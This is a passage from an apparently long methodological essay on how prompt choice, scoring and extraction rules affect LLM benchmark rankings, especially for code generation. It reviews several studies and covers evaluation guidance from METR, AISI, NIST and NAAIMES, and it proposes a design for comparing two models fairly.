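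Gao and colleagues plot the results for each prompt but don't print the numbers for code generation. They describe rankings as fairly stable for translating code and for predicting what it does, and as sensitive for some other tasks, but they don't put code generation in either group. Based on the average scores, a paraphrase would have to lower GPT-5's score by ten points more than o3-mini's to change the leader. A difference of less than one point would be enough to reorder o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 Mini.

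The most quoted figure for the stability of model rankings on code is a rank correlation of 0.951 across prompt variants, from *EVALOOOP* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2025). *EVALOOOP* ranks models by how long they last in a repeated test, not by pass rate. A model writes a program, describes it in words, writes a new program from its own description, and continues for up to ten rounds or until a program fails. The 0.951 compares the original ranking of 13 models with the average of five new rankings, each produced with a different wording of the request for a description. Taken separately, the five rankings correlate with the original at 0.91 to 0.98. Qwen3 235B came first every time.

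Fang and colleagues also publish ordinary pass@1 scores, which are more useful here, for the same 13 models with four versions of the task prompt. The problems come from MBPP Plus, a set of 378 short Python exercises. The correlations in this table are new calculations from those scores.

| Change to the prompt | Rank correlation with the original | First place | Largest drop in pass@1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
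| None | | o4-mini | |
| Task description in capital letters | 0.96 | o4-mini | DeepSeek-Coder 7B, from 64.6% to 29.1% |
| Labels "Task" and "Test Case" | 0.94 | o4-mini | DeepSeek-Coder 7B, from 64.6% to 1.1% |
| Extra sentences of instructions | 0.89 | o3-mini | Llama 3.1 8B, from 58.6% to 36.0% |

The correlations are high even though some scores fell sharply. Adding two labels eliminated nearly all of DeepSeek-Coder 7B's correct programs, but it dropped only from 11th place to 13th because only two models ranked below it.

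With the original prompt, o4-mini ranked first, one problem ahead of o3-mini, but o3-mini led by nine problems with the extra instructions. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o tied with the original prompt, then GPT-4.1 led with two of the new prompts and GPT-4o with the third. One would expect these changes in order between models with such close scores.

One pair of models with a large gap between them also switched order. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B led Codestral 22B by 15.5 points with the original prompt but trailed it by 12.4 after the researchers added the extra instructions, which mostly told the model to follow the specification and handle unusual cases. In most pairs with a large gap, the same model stayed ahead through all three changes, but a model that performs poorly with a particular prompt can lose even a large lead.

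### Is the instability in the models or in the scoring?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the way evaluators score answers. A rigid scoring rule can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording. If one prompt leads to more such answers, the model's score falls even though it got just as many questions right.

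They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. They scored the results once with conventional rules, including likelihood scoring for multiple-choice questions, and once with another language model that judged whether each written answer matched the correct one. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the model rankings from different templates, with the same models in both columns.

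| Benchmark | Conventional rules | Language model as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The change for a single model could be large. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the conventional rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point.

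For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the comparison changes both how the model answers and how the answer is marked. With likelihood scoring, the model never writes an answer, while the judge reads one that it wrote. Some of the improvement may therefore come from asking the question more naturally rather than from more lenient marking. Under either explanation, the instability came more from the evaluation method than from the models' knowledge.

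MATH is the best guide to code. Its conventional scoring uses algebra software to check whether two expressions are equivalent, so it accepts a correct answer in an unexpected form. Running a program against tests is similar, because two solutions to Backspace with different variable names and loops both pass if they print the right output. Rankings on MATH barely depended on the template under either scoring method, so if the objection is right, rankings on code should be fairly stable too. The correlations of 0.89 to 0.96 on MBPP Plus fit that prediction, although both sets of models differ enough in ability to make a high correlation likely anyway.

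### What can still go wrong when the harness runs tests

Running tests avoids the errors that come from matching answers, but the harness first has to get a complete program from the model. DeepSeek-Coder 7B's fall to 1.1% looks more like a failure at this stage than a loss of ability. A model that solves almost two thirds of a set of exercises is unlikely to lose that ability because the prompt contains the word "Task". It may have answered in a form that the harness couldn't extract, or continued the labelled layout instead of writing a function. Fang and colleagues don't report the cause.

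*Brittlebench* has a similar problem on HumanEval, where it tested two models. Changes to individual words, such as typing errors and split words, lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8% and Qwen3 32B's from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models had copied the damaged words into their programs, producing code such as "i nt(numbe r)", which can't run. Failing these programs was correct, but the changes weren't harmless, because a stray space that a reader can ignore in an English sentence breaks a program when it's in a variable name.

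*Brittlebench*'s scores on unaltered prompts also look suspiciously low. It reports 37.2% for Qwen3 32B on HumanEval, whereas Huang and colleagues measured 71.1% for the same model, with reasoning switched off, on HumanEval Pro, a harder version of the benchmark. This suggests that the *Brittlebench* harness was failing to count correct programs even before the prompts were changed.

Output limits can reorder models as well. The 2,048-token cap may have cut off some of Claude's programs after long proofs, and Fang and colleagues allowed only 1,024 tokens. In their ranking of 96 models by pass rate, the standard version of Qwen3 4B came 59th and the version trained to reason at length came 90th, probably because the reasoning version often ran out of tokens before writing a program. Pan and colleagues allowed 30 tokens for the question about defects, so a model whose template led it to explain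 itself first could have run out before answering.

Some evaluators try to prevent extraction failures. Gao and colleagues have a language model extract the program when the usual method of finding the code block fails or gives an unclear result, and they then run the tests as normal. This seems a better use of a language model than having it judge whether the code is correct. Pan and colleagues inspected a sample of responses and repaired their extraction software, but they still counted a response as a failure if the model had written the wrong markers, which they regard as poor instruction-following.

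I think they have a point. If the markers are wrong, someone who feeds responses straight into other software loses the program, while someone who reads the response can still copy out the code. The resulting fall in pass rate can therefore be a fair result for the first user and a scoring error for the second.

The best evidence against Hua and colleagues' argument comes from their own data. They had people check the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, with one model answering each question under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. On MATH, where rankings were very stable, the figure was 32%. So the prompt changed whether answers were correct, not just whether the scoring recognised them. Most of these changes cancelled out in the totals, but a small remainder can change the order of two models with close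 scores. Rankings on GPQA also remained unstable with the judge, at a correlation of 0.50.

The objection has some support, because the most dramatic results are mostly from cases where scoring could have missed a correct answer. Mixtral's rise from 11th place depended on likelihood scoring, and the sharp drops on HumanEval and MBPP Plus probably had more to do with format than with algorithms. If a better harness removed those cases, the remaining ranking changes on code might mainly be swaps between models a few points apart.

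None of these studies directly tested whether scoring explains why model rankings differ between prompts on code writing. The test would take fairly little compute because it could reuse stored responses. An evaluator could extract the programs from responses to several prompts, once with strict rules and once with lenient ones, and compare the rank correlations. Truncated responses would need a new run with a higher length limit. If the rankings still disagreed after that, scoring would no longer be a plausible explanation.

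## How to choose and report prompts when comparing models

An evaluator comparing two models has to decide which prompts to give each one, and that decision can change which model scores higher. The usual options are to give both models the same prompt, average their scores over several prompts, or look for the best prompt for each model.

| Prompt | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
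| 1 | 52 | 48 |
| 2 | 40 | 47 |
| 3 | 43 | 49 |
| Average | 45 | 48 |
| Best | 52 | 49 |

Model A leads if both models get prompt 1, and B leads if they get prompt 2 or 3. B has the higher average, but A has the highest single score. A company that will use prompt 1 with whichever model it buys should choose A, while one whose staff will write their own prompts should probably choose B.

### One prompt for every model

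When two models get the same prompt, a gap between their pass rates can't come from different instructions or from an evaluator who worked harder on one of them. The test takes few resources and is easy to repeat, and it is the right one for a buyer whose prompt is fixed. Most coding benchmarks use a shared prompt. Gao and colleagues list seven benchmarks besides their own, including HumanEval, BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench, and mark all seven as using a single prompt.

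But the same instructions may not suit both models equally. A ban on any text outside the program, for example, handicaps an ordinary model far more than a reasoning model. A low score may therefore reflect the prompt more than the model. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, makes this point about measuring a model's capabilities. It also warns that models trained on a benchmark's format may score higher than they would on unfamiliar problems. Developers can train models this way when a prompt is public and never changes.

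### The average over several prompts

Averaging over prompts makes sense when many people will use a model and each will phrase requests differently. It also makes the result depend less on one unusually good or bad prompt. In discussing code review and vulnerability detection, Gao and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked from 3rd to 18th among their models, depending on the prompt. Its scores may not have changed much, because the average scores of all 26 models on code review lie within five points of each other, so a small change in score can move a model many places.

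It is hard to decide which prompts count as typical. Gao and colleagues used an original prompt and two GPT-4o paraphrases of it, which are not a sample of what programmers type. One unusual prompt can also dominate the results. Messing had five prompts for the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, but one left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the output limit cut off many of the responses. He excluded that prompt, and the remaining four accounted for 2.7% of the error variance. Keeping it and counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised that share to 70%.

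Excluding the prompt makes sense for studying how wording affects knowledge, but less sense for someone whose users often forget to specify a format. An average across prompts can also understate the pass rate a careful user would get, since that user would soon stop using a prompt that works badly.

### The best prompt for each model

A model's score on a generic prompt is of little use to a company that plans to spend weeks adapting its software to that model. Safety evaluators have another reason to search for good prompts, because a poor one could leave a dangerous ability undetected. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this search elicitation. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research indicates that elicitation can improve performance as much as training a model with five to twenty times the computing power.

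However, the score then depends on the skill and effort of whoever searched for the prompts. Equal effort is also hard to define. Even if each model gets ten trials, those trials cost far more for a model that writes long responses, and an evaluator who knows one company's models well will probably write better prompts for them.

Aali and colleagues put nearly equal effort into prompts for each of their six models by running the same two automatic searches for each, with 16 trials for one search and 13 for the other. The first search collects worked examples that the model solved correctly, tries random sets of them in the prompt, and keeps the best set. The second also varies the instructions. Both searches used only training problems, which were separate from the test problems.

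Searching for a separate prompt for each model improved accuracy very little over giving every model the same simple request for reasoning. Averaged over the models and seven benchmarks, accuracy was 60.5% with the standard prompt, 66.2% with chain of thought and 66.3% with the searches. None of the benchmarks involved writing code, so the searches might help more with contest problems.

A search can also produce a worse prompt than the standard one. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5% with the prompt from the second search, 64.7% with the standard prompt and 68.5% with chain of thought. The search used only 35 problems for training and 35 for comparing candidate prompts, so the chosen prompt may have just happened to do well on those few.

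### Why the best of many prompts scores too high

If an evaluator tries several prompts on the test problems and reports the highest score, part of that score is luck. Messing gives a formula for the expected inflation when the prompts are equally good:

inflation = E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

K is the number of prompts and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each score. The Z's are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the first factor is the average value of the largest draw. This factor is about 0.56 for two prompts, 1.54 for ten and 2.3 for 63.

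If a model writes one program for each of 165 problems, run-to-run variation alone might give its pass rate a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The best of ten equally good prompts would then appear 2.6 points better than it is, and the best of 63 about 4 points better. Another model tested with only one prompt would trail by that much even if the two models were identical. Running each prompt ten times would cut the inflation for ten prompts to about 0.8 points, but it wouldn't remove the advantage of a prompt that happens to suit these particular problems.

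Giving both models the same number of tries on the test problems doesn't fully solve this, because the model with noisier scores still gets a larger boost.

Even a careful search can leave some of this bias. Aali and colleagues kept the test problems out of their searches, but to compare models under their best prompts, they chose the best of five methods for each model by test score. On MMLU-Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score came from the second search and o3 Mini's from a plain prompt without a request for reasoning. These scores are therefore probably a little too high, by an amount that may differ between the two models.

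The remedy is to choose prompts on one set of problems and report scores on another. NAAIMES describes failing to do this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends three separate sets:

| Set | Suggested size | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploratory | About 2–5 problems | Trying things by hand and reading the responses |
| Tuning | 70–80% of problems | Comparing prompts and settings |
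| Evaluation | 20–30% of problems | The final score only |

These percentages are only a rule of thumb and would work badly for a small contest benchmark. Keeping 20–30% of the 165 CodeContests test problems would leave 33 to 50, and a 25% pass rate on those would have a standard error of 6 to 7.5 points. It would be better to tune on other contest problems and save all 165 for the final test. Zheng and colleagues did this only for their first round of selection.

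The tuning problems should be about as hard and as recent as the test problems. If a model has memorized solutions to older problems, almost any prompt will seem to work. Each model should also be tuned with the same number of candidate prompts and generated programs, and the evaluator should publish the rejected prompts along with the selected one.

### How often the best prompt changes

Even when a prompt is chosen on separate problems, a different sample of those problems can produce a different winner. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*. They wrote 20 prompts for each of two benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU, and tested them on Mistral 7B, Phi-3 Mini and Qwen2.5 7B. For each sample size, they drew five random samples of questions. The models always chose their most likely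 next token, so differences in the results came mainly from which questions were sampled.

The table shows results for samples of 200 questions. The second column of numbers shows how many different prompts ranked first across the five samples.

| Model and benchmark | Average rank correlation between samples | Different winners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 0.88 | 3 |
| Phi, GSM8K | 0.91 | 3 |
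| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.67 | 3 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 0.60 | 5 |
| Phi, MMLU | 0.82 | 3 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.86 | 4 |

Good and bad prompts were mostly the same across samples, but the best prompt varied. Du and colleagues found that most of the instability was among prompts with similar average scores. A user who picks the wrong one of these loses little, because the best prompt would have been only slightly better. The error matters more in a report that uses the top prompt's score as the model's score, because luck inflates that score.

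To make the choice safer, Du and colleagues propose ranking prompts by a lower confidence bound instead of the average:

LCB = m − z × s / √K

Here m is a prompt's average score over K samples, s is the standard deviation of those scores, and z scales the penalty for inconsistency. They used z = 1. Suppose prompt A scores 52, 40, 56 and 44 on four samples, and prompt B scores 46, 48, 47 and 47. A has the higher average, 48 against 47, but its standard deviation is 7.3, so its lower bound is 48 − 7.3/2, or about 44.3. B's standard deviation is 0.8 and its lower bound is 46.6, so the rule selects B.

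Du and colleagues tested the rule by choosing a prompt on four samples and scoring it on the fifth, with each sample taking a turn as the fifth. The rule did better than the average in six of the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and sample size, worse in four and equally well in eight. Two of the four losses were on GSM8K, even though Du and colleagues describe the rule as consistently matching or improving on the average for that benchmark.

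The largest gain was for Qwen on samples of 50 GSM8K questions, where accuracy rose from 22.8% to 31.2%. Without that result, the average difference between the two methods would be almost exactly zero. The gain may be due to chance, because Qwen's accuracy on those samples had a standard deviation of about 13 points.

A weakness in the rule might explain these results. All the prompts are tested on the same questions, so a hard sample lowers all their scores together. This increases each prompt's standard deviation without affecting which prompt is better. A rule based on the differences between prompts on each sample would remove that shared variation.

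### When one party picks everyone's prompts

In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) studied how much favourable prompts could change the MTEB leaderboard. They tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. Many of these models take a short instruction, and MTEB lets developers supply their own. The experiment used six small models, 11 English datasets and about 40 prompts per dataset, all written by language models.

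Any of the six models can come first if it gets its best prompt for each dataset and the others get their worst, even BGE-small, which came last with the default prompts. Nobody could do this on the real leaderboard, because developers choose prompts only for their own models. It could happen in a company's own report, where one party runs every model.

A developer who optimises only its own prompts gains much less. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen write that BGE-large rises from fifth place to third when its rivals keep their default prompts. However, when they repeat the ranking on 1,000 random resamples of the datasets and prompts, BGE-large's average rank improves only from 4.05 to 3.90, and the model it supposedly overtakes still averages 3.1. Most of the movement in the extreme case therefore comes from giving rivals bad prompts, so a reader of a company's comparison should check the competing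 models' prompts first.

Some of the effects were due to missing information rather than phrasing. On a task that involved detecting reviews that describe something that didn't happen, the model KaLM scored 0.81 with the prompt "Assign a category to this text" and 0.96 with a prompt that named the task. The default prompt for the three BGE models was about searching for relevant passages, even when the task was to classify the sentiment of tweets. Contest problems state the task in full, so prompts are less likely to cause this kind of failure. But evaluators can handicap a rival's coding model in other ways, such as by setting a low output limit.

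### What evaluators disclose

A pass rate is hard to interpret without the exact prompt, the sampling settings and some measure of error. A LiveCodeBench score also needs its date window, which the report on Nemotron-Cascade 2 gives.

Messing found that SWE-bench and Tau-bench, two benchmarks for AI agents, report scores without a margin of error. OpenAI's system cards include one, but it reflects only the variation between repeated attempts at the same problems, and OpenAI warns that it can therefore be too small.

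Messing also reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, using results from 17 models on 89 tasks in six harnesses. The published intervals, which again account only for variation between repeated attempts, don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. After he allowed for the choice of tasks and harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The published intervals therefore make close rankings look more certain than they are, although overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally good.

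### What official guidance recommends

The NAAIMES guide recommends scoring every model by the same rules, but whether to give them all the same prompt depends on the purpose of the evaluation. It recommends holding prompts and settings constant to test how a specific prompt works, and adapting them to find out what a model can do. It also says evaluators should record every change they try, why they tried it and what effect it had.

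The guide builds on AI 800-2, a draft by NIST, the US standards agency. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft's voluntary practices cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. In a separate publication, AI 800-3, NIST used data from 22 models on three benchmarks to illustrate statistical models that often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods. As Messing notes, AI 800-3 distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent.

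According to NAAIMES, an appendix to the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results carry over to real conditions. An evaluator could meet that requirement with any of the three prompt policies if the policy matches how people will use the model.

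METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, has the most detailed advice on getting the best out of a model. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) divides failures into three kinds, which translate to contest problems roughly as follows:

| METR's category | Example on a contest problem | METR's advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious | The model forgets the code markers, so the harness finds no program | Fix it, even during the final test |
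| Real | The model chooses an algorithm that can't work | Try to fix it during tuning, then count it as a failure |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it during tuning and then count what remains |

METR describes these recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". They are meant to avoid underestimating a dangerous model, not to rank models, so METR tells evaluators not to use their discretion to lower a score by excluding or rerunning attempts. An evaluator comparing two models can still repair spurious failures, but should write down the rules beforehand and apply them to both, because more generous repairs for one model would be unfair to the other.

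METR's companion protocol (2024) considers elicitation sufficient if another team could not rapidly and predictably improve the model's results. Meeting this standard can take more effort for some models than for others. If one model works well immediately and another needs a week of adjustments, spending equal effort on both would understate the second model's ability.

METR still separates tuning from testing. In its regularly updated comparison, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR chooses a suitable scaffold for each model on a small set of tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set and checks whether the model had enough tokens. AISI similarly asks its researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data out of tuning, and report techniques that didn't work.

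### A design for 10,000 programs

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare two models, can generate at most 5,000 programs from each, and has 450 recent contest problems. The evaluator writes ten prompts that request the same output format but differ in wording and in whether they ask for a plan, and sets aside 50 problems for a pilot.

In the pilot, each model writes 1,000 programs, two for each problem with each prompt. That leaves 4,000 per model for the main test. The table shows the standard error of the gap between the models' average scores for several ways of dividing those 4,000 programs. Two of these are included only for comparison, because they would need 1,000 problems or 20 prompts, which the evaluator doesn't have.

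| Problems | Prompts | Repeats | Standard error of the gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 1 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 400 | 5 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 20 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 400 | 10 | 1 | 2.2 |

These figures come from the error formula for a gap between two models, with E = 0.04, F = 0.035², G = 0.02 and D = 0.05. F reflects how well particular prompts suit particular models, and its value is the square of the 3.5-point standard deviation that Messing estimated for models and harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0. D is close to the run-to-run variation that Zhou and colleagues measured on LeetCode problems. E and G are guesses.

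With these values, the best choice is to use 400 problems and ten prompts, with one program for each combination. If prompts affected the two models more similarly, with a standard deviation of only 1 point, 1,000 problems with four prompts would give a smaller error, so collecting more problems would be worthwhile. The pilot roughly indicates which case applies. Messing's test on MMLU supports dividing a budget this way. Asking every question three times with one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding questions first and then, when those ran out, adding prompts.

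The evaluator can use the same 4,000 programs for all three prompt policies by naming one of the ten prompts in advance as the shared prompt, averaging over all ten, and using the pilot to choose the best prompt for each model. With only 100 programs per prompt, the pilot will often miss the best prompt. But the chosen prompt's score in the main test will be free of selection bias, because the main test uses different problems from the pilot.

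Generating several programs per problem is more useful if evaluators care only about the prompt the models share, because the effects of that prompt's peculiarities are then part of the result they want, not a source of error. With 400 problems, going from one program per problem to ten lowers the standard error of the gap between models from about 2.3 points to 1.8.

### What to hold constant and what to log

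| Item | Rule | What to log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output limit | Same for both models, well above the longest normal response in the pilot | Tokens per response and responses that reached the limit |
| Effort setting | Chosen in advance to suit the purpose | The setting, reasoning tokens and cost |
| Temperature | Same for both models | The value and any other sampling settings |
| Code extraction | Same rules, fixed before the main test | Responses in which the harness found no program |
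| Tests | Same tests, time limits and machine, in random order | The verdict for every program, such as wrong answer or time limit exceeded |
| Model | Same version and provider throughout | Version, provider and date |

The effort setting is the hardest to match, because two companies' "medium" settings may produce very different amounts of reasoning. An evaluator could match cost instead, or test each model at several settings. The output limit needs similar care. AISI reports that raising the limit on AI agents' computing power changes both their measured ability and how fast the leading models appear to improve.

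The provider can affect results because companies hosting the same model can run it with different context lengths or numerical precision. NAAIMES advises comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. It also recommends keeping full logs that include the prompt templates and the version of the evaluation code, and labelling each run as debugging, development or final. NAAIMES and METR warn that results can vary even at a temperature of zero.

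Checking the logs for truncated responses can change the conclusion of a comparison. If 3% of model A's responses reach the output limit but only 0.5% of model B's do, the limit could be lowering A's pass rate by up to 3 points and B's by at most half a point. A 2-point lead for B could then be due entirely to the limit, so the evaluator would need to rerun the truncated responses of both models with a higher limit before concluding that B is better.

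### When one model is better

Before the main test, the evaluator should decide which prompt policy matters and how large a lead would be worth acting on. NAAIMES describes preregistering such plans, or writing them down in advance, as best practice. Without a written plan, the evaluator may be tempted to run all three comparisons and report whichever one the preferred model wins.

Suppose model A leads by an average of 6 points over the ten prompts, with a standard error of 2.2. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 10.4, or slightly wider because there are only ten prompts. The evaluator can say that A is better on average for problems and prompts like these. But if the match between prompts and models varies as much as assumed above, the gap has a standard deviation of about 5 points across prompts, so B would still lead with roughly one prompt in nine.

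| Result | Justified claim |
| --- | --- |
| A's average lead is clearly above zero, and A leads with nearly every prompt | A is better on problems like these for the range of prompts tested |
| A's average lead is clearly above zero, but B clearly leads with some prompts | A is better on average, but not with those prompts |
| A clearly leads with the shared prompt, but not on average | A is better with that prompt |
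| A clearly leads only when each model has its tuned prompt | A does better after this amount of tuning |
| Every interval includes zero | The test can't tell which model is better |

The lead should also survive a more lenient method of extracting code. If it doesn't, A may only be better at following the format.
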